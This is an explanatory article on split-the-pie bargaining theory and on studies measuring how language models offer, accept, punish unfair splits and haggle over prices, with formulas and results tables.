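# How language models bargain over a fixed sum: fair splits, concessions and hardball opponents

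## What is a split-the-pie game, and what counts as fair, conceding or hardball play?

A split-the-pie game is a negotiation in which two sides divide a fixed amount, so more for one means less for the other. In most real negotiations, both sides can gain by trading one issue for another. For example, a buyer who cares mainly about the delivery date might pay more to a seller who cares mainly about the price, in return for earlier delivery. A split-the-pie game has one issue and nothing to trade it for, so each side decides only how much to ask for, how far to move, and whether to walk away rather than accept less.

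Economists have used such games for decades to study people. Researchers now use them to study large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because businesses and consumers have begun to let software agents built on these models buy, sell and settle disputes for them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) argues that the model's strategic habits then determine what the agent's user gets.

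Whether an offer is fair, weak or aggressive depends a good deal on the rules. Suppose two agents, A and B, have $100 to divide.

### Three sets of rules for the same $100

In the ultimatum game, A proposes a split and B either accepts it or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Standard theory assumes that each side cares only about its own money and knows the other does too. The solution starts with B's decision. If A offers $1 out of $100, B can have $1 or nothing, so B takes the dollar. A can predict this, so A offers $1 and keeps $99. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) uses this outcome as its benchmark for rational play, in which the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts any amount above zero.

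B could announce beforehand that it will refuse anything below $40. If A believed this, A would offer $40, and the result would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. But B's threat is not credible, because if A offered only $1, refusing it would cost B a dollar. Theorists therefore usually apply a stricter test called subgame perfection, which rules out plans that a player would not want to follow when the time came, and the only outcome that passes is the one in which A keeps nearly everything.

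In the demand game, A and B simultaneously name the amount each wants. If the two demands add up to $100 or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose A demands $70 and B demands $30. If A asks for more, the total goes over $100 and A loses the $70. If A asks for less, A gets less. The same goes for B, so neither has a reason to change and the pair of demands is an equilibrium. This is true of any demands that add up to exactly $100, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, so in whole dollars there are 101 equilibria of this kind. Demands that add up to less than $100 are not an equilibrium, since either side could claim the leftover. There is also an equilibrium with no deal, in which both sides demand the full $100 and neither can do better by changing its demand alone.

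So equilibrium reasoning alone does not pick out 50-50 in the demand game. The economist Rasmusen has suggested an addition that does. In his model, acting tough wins a player a bigger share but makes a breakdown more likely. A player who stands to get $80 loses $80 if the talks collapse, while the other side loses only $20. The player with the bigger share therefore has less reason to be tough, and the split settles at exactly half if the two sides are alike. If one side has more bargaining strength, the same model can produce an uneven split.

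The third set of rules is alternating offers, which is the closest to ordinary haggling. A proposes a split. If B refuses, B makes a counter-proposal, and so on until somebody accepts. What keeps the players from arguing forever is that delay is costly. Theorists express this with a discount factor, written δ, which measures patience: if δ is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that when both discount factors are fixed and known, only one split survives the subgame-perfection test. The side that makes the first offer gets

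(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

of the pie, where δ1 is the first mover's patience and δ2 is the other side's.

To derive the formula, let x be the share A keeps when A proposes, and y the share B keeps when B proposes. A must leave B just enough that B gains nothing by waiting. If B waits one round, B can get y, which is worth δ2y today, so 1 − x = δ2y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ1x. Solving for x gives Rubinstein's share.

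If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%. A keeps $52.63 and offers B $47.37. B could refuse and claim $52.63 in the next round, but that is worth only 0.9 × $52.63 = $47.37 now, so B accepts. If A's patience stays at 0.9 and B's drops to 0.8, A's share rises to 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%. If the impatient side moves first, it gets only 35.7%. Going first therefore helps, but much less than patience does. As both sides become perfectly patient, the split approaches 50-50. The theory also predicts no haggling, because the first offer is accepted in all of these cases.

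The result depends on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed fee. If the fee is $1 for A and $2 for B, A gets the entire $100, but if the fees are swapped, A gets $1. The result also changes when the players know which round is last, because whoever proposes in that round is playing the ultimatum game. With two rounds and a patience of 0.9 for each player, B could take nearly the whole $100 in round two, so A has to offer about $90 in round one.

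### Haggling over a price is the same problem

Many experiments with language models use a sale instead of a pile of cash. Say a seller can supply an item at a cost of $1,000 and a buyer values it at $1,100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which they would still rather trade than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $100 gap (the surplus) is the pie. The seller's surplus share is

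(price − cost) / (value − cost),

and the buyer gets the rest. A price of $1,050 is an even split. A price of $1,080 gives the seller 80%.

Rubinstein's result applies directly to a seller and a buyer bargaining over a price. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) write the price as p = c + (v − c)(1 − δb)/(1 − δsδb), where c is the seller's cost, v is the buyer's value, and δs and δb are the patience of the seller, who moves first, and the buyer. When δs and δb are both 0.9, the price is $1,052.63. They also measure normalized price bias, the seller's share of the surplus minus one half, so zero means an even split and a positive number means the seller did better.

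The conversion matters because readers can't tell much about who won from the price alone. A $50 discount on this item is half of the pie. If the buyer had valued the item at $1,900, the same discount would be less than 6% of the pie.

An even split of the surplus is also easy to confuse with the midpoint between two offers. If the seller opens at $2,000 and the buyer at $1,000, the midpoint is $1,500, which is $400 above the most the buyer can sensibly pay. In the $100 game, if the opponent opens by demanding $90 and a fair-minded player opens by demanding $50, meeting in the middle gives the opponent $70. An opening number that pulls the final result towards itself is called an anchor. Anchors are one reason a player who looks reasonable at every step can still get a poor deal.

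Rubinstein's formula assumes that both sides know the seller's cost and the buyer's value, but in most real sales neither side knows both. Deng and colleagues therefore compare their agents with the formula only in experiments where each side knows the other's number. In the other experiments, they judge the agents by how many good deals they close and how near the prices are to the midpoint.

### Four ways to play

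It helps to think of a bargaining strategy as a rule that turns what has happened so far into the next demand. Four such rules cover most of the behavior that matters here:

- Fair split: ask for half and stay there.
- Conceding: open high, then come down by a set amount every round, whatever the opponent does. In the example below the amount is $20.
- Tit-for-tat: open high, then copy the opponent's last move. If the opponent gives up $4, give up $4. If it gives up nothing, give up nothing.
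- Hardball: demand clearly more than half and hold it. Here the demand is $80.

Each rule also needs a way to decide when to accept an offer. In *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, an agent accepts when the opponent's offer is at least as good for it as the demand it was about to make.

The table shows how each of the four rules plays against the same opponent, who speaks first in each round and concedes slowly. Every figure is the amount a side asks to keep.

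| Round | Opponent | Fair split | Conceding | Tit-for-tat | Hardball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $50 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | $76 | $50 | $60 | $76 | $80 |
| 3 | $76 | $50 | $40 | $76 | $80 |
| 4 | $70 | $50 | accepts $30 | $70 | $80 |

After four rounds, only the conceding player has a deal, and it is a bad one. The other three have no deal yet, but the opponent is lowering its demands and they may do better later.

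Now suppose the opponent plays hardball too and keeps demanding $80. The conceding player lowers its demand to $20 in round four and gets it. The fair-split, tit-for-tat and hardball players never reach an agreement. Hardball therefore earns a lot against opponents who concede and nothing against everyone else, so its value depends on how many of each a player expects to meet.

Tit-for-tat protects a player from this kind of exploitation, but if two tit-for-tat players both open at $80, each waits for the other to move. Sierra and colleagues note that such a pair might negotiate forever without a time limit. In their example of the rule working well, a client raises an offer from £10 to £12, and the server then lowers its price from £25 to £23. They also describe versions that copy percentage changes instead of amounts, or average over several past moves, and one that adds a small random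 step to help break a deadlock.

Real negotiators mix these rules, and software can too. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes agents that compute a weighted average of several rules. If a conceding rule gives a demand of $60, tit-for-tat gives $76, and the conceding rule has three times the weight, the agent asks for $64. Shrinking demands in a transcript could come from a player who always concedes or from one who is responding to the other side's concessions. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary what the opponent does.

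### How quickly a player concedes

Two players can start and finish at the same numbers and still bargain very differently, because one gives way early and the other holds out until the end. A standard way to describe this for a buyer is the curve

p(t) = pmin + (pmax − pmin) t^(1/e).

Here p(t) is the buyer's offer, pmin is the opening bid, pmax is the buyer's reservation price, and t is the fraction of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1. The number e sets the shape. For a buyer who opens at $1,000 and can go up to $1,100, the offers look like this:

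| Time gone | e = 5 | e = 1 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,076 | $1,025 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $1,087 | $1,050 | $1,003 |
| 90% | $1,098 | $1,090 | $1,059 |
| 100% | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,100 |

An e above 1 means early concessions and an e below 1 means late ones. At the halfway point, t^(1/e) is 0.87 when e is 5 and only 0.03 when e is 0.2. Faratin and colleagues call an early conceder a "Conceder" and a late one "Boulware", and Sierra and colleagues use the same names but write β instead of e. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) prints this formula with the two labels swapped. The error does not affect the paper's measurements of language models, which come from fitting a different, S-shaped curve.

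As e gets closer to zero, the buyer's offer stays flat for almost the whole negotiation, and until the deadline nobody could distinguish this Boulware buyer from a hardball player. At the last moment, though, the Boulware buyer does go to its limit. Sierra and colleagues prove that two sides will always reach a deal if they both follow time-based curves like these, share a deadline, and have reservation prices that leave room for one, whereas two hardball players have no such guarantee.

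### What people do

People do not play the ultimatum game as the theory above predicts. Araujo and Uhlig, summarizing earlier reviews, report that human proposers offer slightly more than 40% of the money on average, and most often offer 50%. Affonso reports a similar mean of 40% across 37 cross-cultural studies. Responders often refuse low offers, even though refusing costs them money.

Researchers usually compare language models against these numbers, but the same offer can have different motives. A proposer who offers $45 might value fairness, or might be entirely selfish and worried that B will refuse $10. Responders' choices reveal more about motive, since a player who turns down $10 in a one-off game is giving up money for something else. Demands in the demand game are as ambiguous as proposals, because a player might ask for $50 on principle or just from a guess about what the other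 side will ask for.

The human benchmark in price haggling is closer to an even split. Shah and colleagues use data from an earlier experiment in which people bargained over a house. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, and neither knew the other's. The median deal was $230,000, the midpoint, both when people could talk freely and when they could only exchange numbers.

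### Why the share is only half of the result

Most studies of bargaining report a surplus share and an agreement rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal. Either number can be misleading on its own.

Over many $100 games, an agent that gets 80% of the pie when it closes a deal, but closes only half the time, averages $40 a game. An agent that gets 50% and closes 95% of the time averages $47.50, so judging them only by their closed deals would favor the wrong one. The agreement rate alone is also misleading, because the easiest way to close every deal is to give in. A player who always settles for $20 has a perfect agreement rate but averages only $20. Because the tough agent often fails to close, its opponents average just $10 against it, and half of the money on offer goes to nobody.

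Averaging only over closed deals also overstates how well a tough agent negotiates, because such an agent closes deals mostly with opponents who concede.

Three sample conversations from Deng and colleagues show that an even average split can come from uneven deals. Both agents ran on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model that is now several generations old. Each time, the seller's cost was $1,000, the buyer's value was $1,100, and the seller opened at $2,000. In one conversation the buyer accepted $1,100, so the seller got the whole $100 surplus. In another the seller accepted $1,000 and got none of it. In the third, the buyer offered $1,050, an even split, but the seller countered with $1,200 and the buyer left. None of the three conversations ended in a fair split, even though the seller's average share of the surplus in the two closed deals was 50%. The paper prints these conversations as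 illustrations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

For this reason, Deng and colleagues score efficiency separately from who got the better of the deals. Their measure of efficiency, gains from trade, is the total surplus from the deals the agents closed divided by the surplus that was available. The price of a closed deal doesn't affect this measure, since a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. They use the normalized price bias to see which side got the better of the deals.

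Players can bargain well and still reach agreement less than 100% of the time. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's value, they should not make a deal. Even when a deal would benefit both, two rational players who do not know each other's reservation prices will sometimes miss it, because each has a reason to bargain as if its limit were tighter than it is. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining procedure can prevent all of these missed deals. Deng and colleagues cite a later result that puts the achievable efficiency in such settings at about 74%. They caution that its assumptions do not match their experiment, in which the agents have no stated beliefs about each other's limits.

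## What do models offer and accept when there is only one round?

With only one round, a model can't test the other side or soften its position later. Its strategy is a single number, either the share it offers, the share it demands or the least it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig have the most detailed results on offers and acceptances. In early 2026 they published an experiment in which six language models played both roles in the ultimatum game.

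### What six models offer

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, Mistral 7B, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. (The B stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.) All except GPT-5 mini ran on a consumer laptop. These are small, cheap models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

Each model had to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. It either played for itself or advised a human user, and the responder was either a person or another AI, which makes 16 versions of the question. Araujo and Uhlig kept the wording plain on purpose. In one version, they gave the model the rules of the game, told it that it had $10 to divide between itself and a person, and asked how much it proposed and why. The prompt didn't give the model a personality or mention profit or fairness. There was no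 money and no live opponent, so the models got no feedback on whether their offers would have succeeded.

Every answer came from a fresh session. Araujo and Uhlig first collected 100 answers per version, then switched to 50 because the answers barely varied. After dropping incomplete answers and those where the amounts did not add up to the pie, they had 779 to 1,600 offers per model. The table gives each model's average offer and the smallest share it would accept as the responder, according to its answers.

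| Model | Average offer | Least it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer a little over 40% on average. The larger Llama's average is the closest to this of the six models, but it combines very different answers. The next table splits the offers by whom the model plays for and whom it faces. The figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Araujo and Uhlig report, averaged over the pie sizes. The smaller Llama is missing because its usable answers do not cover every pie size in every pairing.

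| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising a user, against an AI | Advising a user, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 20% | 43% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 50% | 10% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 73% | 3% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 67% | 62% | 62% |

The larger Llama offered almost the whole pie when it played for itself against another AI, but it advised a user in the same position to keep almost all of it. Araujo and Uhlig describe this as a fall in the offer from 91.6% of the pie to about 20%. Those figures are for a $10 pie and come from a simpler regression, which assumes that advising a user changes the offer by the same amount whether the responder is an AI or a person. Without that assumption, the recommended offer averages 3% to an AI and 18% to a person.

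GPT-5 mini also recommended smaller offers when a user's money was at stake, and so did DeepSeek when the responder was an AI. Gemma's advice depended heavily on the responder, and Mistral's offers changed much less than the larger Llama's. A model loses little by giving away its own $10, because it has nothing to spend the money on. A deployed negotiating agent bargains with somebody else's money, so the advising columns are probably more useful to anyone who plans to deploy one.

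Araujo and Uhlig also conclude that models are usually more generous to people than to other AIs. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek fit this pattern well. Gemma is more generous to other AIs, and it advised users facing a person to offer almost nothing.

### Bigger pies, smaller shares

The size of the pie affected the percentage split for most of these models, though in the simplest theory it shouldn't. Each tenfold increase in the pie lowered the average offer by 13 percentage points for the smaller Llama, 9 for the larger one, and about 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. Gemma's average offer rose by about 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed.

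These averages also combine very different results. Nearly all of DeepSeek's drop came from games it played for itself against another AI, where its offer fell by 16 points for each tenfold increase in the pie. It offered a person half whether the pie was $10 or $10,000. Gemma's offers to another AI fell by 15 points per tenfold increase when it played for itself but rose by 29 points when it advised a user, so it advised the users with the most money at stake to give away the largest share.

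Offering a smaller share of a larger sum isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who would turn down $1 out of $10 might well take $1,000 out of $10,000, and a proposer who expects this can safely offer a smaller share. Gemma's advice to users is harder to defend on similar grounds.

Four of the models also tend to give the same answer to the same question, though a small change to the question can completely change the answer. Regressions that account for the pie size and the two players explain between 84% and 94% of the variation in these models' offers, compared with 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral.

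In their written reasons, the models often describe refusal as the main danger. Many of the reasons mention fairness, but mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. In one case, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, saying this would make a deal more likely without leaving the user destitute. GPT-5 mini came closer to textbook reasoning, writing that "offering 1% maximizes our return." Other reasons contain plain errors, such as an appeal to tit-for-tat in a game with no second round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of how it chose its number. They suspect that training models to be helpful contributes to the generosity, but their experiment doesn't test this.

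### What the same models would accept

Araujo and Uhlig asked each model, as responder, for the lowest share it would accept. They did not then make low offers to test whether the models would stick to these stated limits.

GPT-5 mini accepted almost any offer. Mistral's minimum was close to half, though its answers varied considerably. The smaller Llama required at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, when it accepted far less. DeepSeek and Gemma had minimums of 20% to 24% when the sum was $10, and these fell by about 6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the sum.

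The larger Llama would usually accept about 3% of the sum. But when it played against another AI and the money was its own, the minimum it would accept rose by about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum. As the proposer in that same pairing, it gave away nearly everything, so the model is hard to describe as either generous or tough.

A proposer who assumes that others think as it does should offer at least the minimum it would accept itself. On average, all six models do, but DeepSeek does not in one pairing. It advised users to offer an AI 10%, which is less than the roughly 20% it required on average when it was the AI receiving an offer from a person.

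### What the offers cost the proposer

Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much money proposers forgo. For offers to a person, they assume that 25% or more is accepted and anything lower is refused. With a $100 pie, a proposer therefore does best by offering $25 and keeping $75. A proposer forgoes a third of that $75 by offering $50, 87% by offering $90, and all of it by offering $10, which is refused. For offers to another AI, the cutoff is the model's own average minimum acceptable offer in that situation.

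By this measure, when the models played for themselves against a person, GPT-5 mini lost about 60% of the possible payoff, Mistral 65%, the smaller Llama 77%, Gemma 80% and the larger Llama 97%. Losses were often lower against another AI, at 8% for GPT-5 mini and 11% for Mistral, but the larger Llama still lost 96%. When the models advised a user who faced a person, losses ranged from 31% for DeepSeek to 100% for Gemma.

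Araujo and Uhlig take this as a sign that models prioritize getting a deal over the proposer's profit. That reading is reasonable for the two Llamas when they play for themselves, since they give away far more than they need to. It doesn't fit Gemma's advice to users facing a person. Gemma recommended an average offer of 3%, well below the 25% cutoff, so its users lost everything. Users who followed DeepSeek's advice for facing an AI also lost everything, because the 10% it recommended was below its own minimum.

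The measure can also be harsh, because it counts an offer just below the cutoff as a total loss. GPT-5 mini lost 96% when it advised users against an AI. Its offers there and the minimum it would accept both averaged about 1%, so many offers presumably fell just short. The measure also assumes a 25% cutoff for people, so even a proposer who splits the sum equally, as people most often do, forgoes a third of the possible payoff.

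### When both sides name a share at once

In the demand game, each side names the amount it wants without needing the other's approval, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the total. Affonso's April 2026 comparison of 25 models from seven developers included this game, with a total of 100 tokens.

Anthropic's Claude models demanded an average of 32% to 41% and offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, so they claimed modest shares in both games. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more, which fits what Araujo and Uhlig found for GPT-5 mini. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, also played against each other, and their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

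Affonso reports average demands but not how often two demands clashed. The averages suggest that most pairs asked for too little. Two models that each demand 41% leave 18 tokens unclaimed, and two that each demand 32% leave 36. Only a pair at the top of the range would exceed the 100 tokens, with a combined demand of 102. But models can clash even when their average demand is below half. If two models each ask for 60 half of the time and 30 the other half, their average demand is 45, but they would clash in a quarter of their games.

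A demand below half isn't proof of modesty, because it can earn more on average than a demand for half. If the other side asks for 50 four times out of five and for 60 the rest of the time, a player who demands 50 gets it in 80% of games and averages 40. A player who demands 40 gets it every time, so also averages 40. If the other side asks for 60 more often than that, the lower demand earns more.

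These results also come from games of ten rounds against the same opponent, not from single rounds. The models could see all earlier rounds, so later demands may be reactions to earlier ones. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, faced only opponents with fixed strategies and played each condition once. Most of the evidence on whether models' demands are compatible with each other therefore comes from the cheaper models.

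Affonso also claims that a model's willingness to cooperate does not predict how much it demands, so a model that cooperates 70% of the time does not demand less in bargaining. He measured cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. His evidence is the 32% to 51% range among the models that played each other. But that group did not include the models that cooperated about 70% of the time, which were Anthropic's frontier models. The claim might hold for the cheaper models, but there is little evidence that it holds for the most cooperative ones.

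### Do models turn down low offers?

Besides asking a model for the minimum it would accept, researchers can make it an offer and see what it does. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* with GPT-4, then among the best models available and now several generations old. They offered it every whole amount from 0 to 10 units of a 10-unit pie, 20 times each. GPT-4 accepted nearly every offer above zero.

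That is the textbook answer, and GPT-4 may have learned it in training. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. The game is famous, so the model had probably seen many discussions of it, along with the rule that a rational player accepts any positive amount.

To see whether GPT-4 could apply the rule elsewhere, Bianchi and colleagues added a third turn. Player 1 makes an offer, Player 2 replies with a counter-offer, and Player 1 then accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the players care only about money, the first offer is irrelevant because the last two turns are an ordinary ultimatum game with the roles swapped. Player 2 should therefore ask for 9 units, and Player 1 should accept the remaining 1. The researchers again set the amount on offer and ran 20 trials for each amount. This time, GPT-4 became less likely to accept as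 the offer became less fair.

They conclude that GPT-4 had learned the right move for the standard game but could not apply it to a new one. That may be so, but the extra turn also changes the position of the player who decides. That player starts with nothing in the standard version, but in the three-turn version has started with the money and already made an offer. People might well find a low counter-offer more insulting in that position, and GPT-4 may have picked up the same reaction from human writing. On either explanation, whether GPT-4 accepted the same amount depended on how the game was set up.

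Bianchi and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 played both sides, the first player's share grew with the sum to be divided, reaching almost 79% at $10 billion. They compare this with human experiments in which refusals fall close to zero as the amounts get very large. Their version of the ultimatum game normally allows counter-offers, so this result is weaker evidence about a single round.

### A model that takes anything but avoids taking too much

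A 2025 study of Gemma-7B, an older and much smaller relative of the Gemma model above, tries to put numbers on a model's sense of fairness. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had it play both roles with pies of 2 to 10 units and repeated each setup 100 times. They then fitted a standard formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which a player's satisfaction is its own money minus a penalty for inequality:

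- if the other side has more: own money − α × (the gap)
- if the other side has less: own money − β × (the gap)

α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Corazzini and colleagues give typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. For Gemma, they estimate an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542. Unlike people, Gemma appears to mind being ahead more than being behind.

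The value of β matters most around 0.5, where a player's preference switches between splitting evenly and keeping everything. Suppose a player with Gemma's β of 0.542 is dividing $100. If it keeps $50, its satisfaction is 50. If it keeps $60, the gap is $20 and its satisfaction is 60 − 0.542 × 20, or about 49. If it keeps all $100, its satisfaction is about 46. This player prefers an even split even when nobody can stop it from taking more. With a typical person's β of 0.25, the same choices give 50, 55 and 75, so under this formula that person would keep everything unless they feared a refusal.

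As the responder, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of α. If a player with an α of 0.454 is offered $20 out of $100, its satisfaction is 20 − 0.454 × 60, or about −7, so it should prefer to refuse and get zero. The formula implies that it would refuse anything below about 24%. The small pies may explain the mismatch. Players could only divide whole units, so the smallest positive offer from a pie of 3 was a third of it, and accepting that doesn't show how a model would treat an offer of 5%. The estimate of β is also uncertain, because Corazzini and colleagues derive it from the average offer. A proposer who only worried about refusal would also offer close to half, and this method would count that as a dislike of being ahead.

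In other versions, the prompt used a name and a pronoun to give the players a male or female identity. Average offers stayed between 46% and 48% in every pairing, but the lowest offer that Gemma would usually accept rose from about 1 unit to about 1.5.

Steering a model towards an emotion can also change how often it rejects unfair offers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, either with instructions in the prompt or by changing its internal activations directly. As an ultimatum responder, the model rejected unfair offers more often when steered towards sadness or disgust, as also happens with people. The money on offer was the same with and without steering, so money alone can't account for the refusals.

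Tak and colleagues also had Qwen3 play a dictator game, where one side divides the money and the other can't refuse. Sadness made it give away more there as well, and fear of refusal can't explain that extra generosity.

### Punishing somebody else's unfair split

Most of the models so far look tolerant of unfair treatment, but *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on costly punishment, seems to show the reverse. The model watches Player 1 divide 30 points with Player 2, who has to take whatever Player 1 gives. The model has 10 points of its own and can either spend some of them to cut Player 1's earnings to zero or do nothing. Player 2 keeps the same amount either way.

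In mid-2025, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with 1,017 agents for each model. Each agent's persona prompt gave the age, gender and psychological test scores of a different human participant who had played the same game. The splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10 in Player 1's favor, and the cost of punishing ranged from 0 to 9 points. Each agent faced every combination once, for 60 decisions in total.

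All four models punished more often than the people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were about 45 times. People punished more as the split got worse, while the models' punishment rate jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed about as high through 20–10. At 16–14, Player 2 gets 46.7% of the points, which is more than the average human proposer offers in an ultimatum game.

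People also punished less when punishing cost them more. The models were less sensitive to the cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost went up. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closer to people's behavior than the other two models but still gave the cost less weight.

The prompt again affected the results, and part of the severity at 16–14 came from asking the models how they felt. In the main experiment, the agents had to rate their emotions after seeing the split and before deciding whether to punish. When Liu and colleagues removed the ratings, punishment dropped. They take this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' choices. A more modest explanation is that the question drew the models' attention to the unfairness.

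### Why punishing and refusing are different tests

Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game and punishing an unfair split in the punishment game can both mean giving up money, but the amount is set differently. In the ultimatum game, the responder gives up exactly what the proposer offered, so refusing 14 points out of 30 costs 14 points. The responder therefore loses more by refusing a slightly unfair offer than a very unfair one. In the punishment game, a computer picks the cost at random, so punishing a 16–14 split can cost the same as punishing a 20–10 split. Punishing was free in a tenth of the trials.

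Refusing an unfair offer also leaves its victim, the responder, with nothing, whereas an observer's punishment takes nothing from the victim, Player 2. The responder is judging its own treatment, while the observer is judging how one stranger treated another.

Punishment doesn't always make the outcome more equal, either. Suppose the observer pays 9 points to punish a 16–14 split. The observer, Player 1 and Player 2 go from 10, 16 and 14 points to 1, 0 and 14. The largest gap between players grows from 6 points to 14, and 25 of the 40 points disappear. A model that does this seems to be enforcing a rule that unequal splits deserve punishment, rather than trying to even out the money.

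So the results do not directly conflict. Without contradicting itself, a model could accept a poor offer because refusing would cost it money and help nobody, and still punish an unfair stranger when the victim keeps their share. It might also have learned separate rules for game theory problems and moral problems from its training data. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had memorized a game theory rule, and Liu and colleagues suggest that their models were applying a moral one.

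The studies can't distinguish between these possibilities because they used different models and very different prompts. The closest overlap is DeepSeek-R1. The 32B version that Araujo and Uhlig tested would accept about a sixth of the total, while the full model punished people who gave away nearly half. But the 32B version is a separate, smaller model, and it played without a persona or questions about its emotions. A proper test would have one model play both games, with the same style of prompt and the same amount of money to lose.

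### Is half the default?

Models don't generally default to offering half, though such offers are common enough that a casual test could easily find one. DeepSeek offered a person half at every pie size when it played for itself, Gemma-7B offered close to half, and the Claude models offered 40% to 50%. But only three of the 20 averages in the table of pairings above are within five percentage points of half. Two are DeepSeek's offers to people, and the third is from Mistral, whose answers varied widely.

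The choice of model matters a lot, since GPT-5 mini stayed far below half in every pairing. The prompt can matter just as much. The larger Llama went from giving an AI nearly everything to giving it nearly nothing when the only change was whether the money belonged to the model or to its user. With the prompt held fixed, most of the models gave much the same answer every time, so it makes more sense to treat each combination of model and prompt as having its own default, which is often not half.

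## How do offers move when both sides can make counter-offers?

With several rounds, a model can open high, see the counter-offer and adjust. Most experiments on this kind of bargaining give two models the rules and a goal, such as getting the best possible price, and let them haggle without telling either to be tough.

Bianchi and colleagues ran an early set of such games on NegotiationArena, the test platform they released in 2024. They matched GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, all now several generations old, against each other. Each ordered pair played 60 games, so every model faced each opponent both as first mover and as second. On each turn, a model wrote private reasoning, a message and a proposal in a fixed format. Its opponent could not see the reasoning.

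### Does it pay to go first?

In NegotiationArena's version of the ultimatum game, Player 1 starts with $100 and Player 2 can make counter-offers for up to eight rounds. If nobody accepts, both get nothing.

Player 1 almost always came out ahead, except when GPT-3.5 had that role. Bianchi and colleagues count a win whenever one side gets more than the other and ignore ties, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a 90–10 one. The payoffs are more informative. Claude 2.1 averaged more than $60 as Player 1 against every opponent, even with failed games included. The Claude models opened by offering about $10 less than the GPT models did, which left them more room to concede later. Player 1 earned less against GPT opponents, partly because more of those games ended without a deal.

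Going first did not help the seller in the platform's sale game. The seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's value was 60, neither side knew the other's number, and the seller opened. For most pairs of models, the average price was below 50, so the buyer got more than half of the surplus. GPT-4 paid only 41 on average as the buyer, which left the seller 5% of the surplus. Some of the low prices came from a misreading, because GPT-3.5 treated the cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get in a fifth of its sale games.

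Player 1's advantage in the ultimatum game may therefore come from starting with the money rather than from speaking first.

### Opening numbers and final prices

Bianchi and colleagues also ran 100 sales with GPT-4 on both sides, drawing the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40 and the buyer's value from 60 to 80. The higher the opening price, the higher the final price tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.716 (1 would mean that ranking the games by either price gives the same order). They interpret this as anchoring, but some of the correlation would appear even if the opening price had no effect of its own, because a seller with a cost of 40 has good reason both to open higher and to hold out for more than a seller with a cost of 20.

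Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, avoid that problem by keeping the seller's cost fixed. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, with each model playing against itself. The two sides bargained over a quantity as well as a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, so the game differs from splitting a fixed sum. Among buyers with the same level of demand, the correlation between the first proposed payment and the final one ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. Different costs can't explain the correlation, but differences between models might, since a model that opens low may also settle low.

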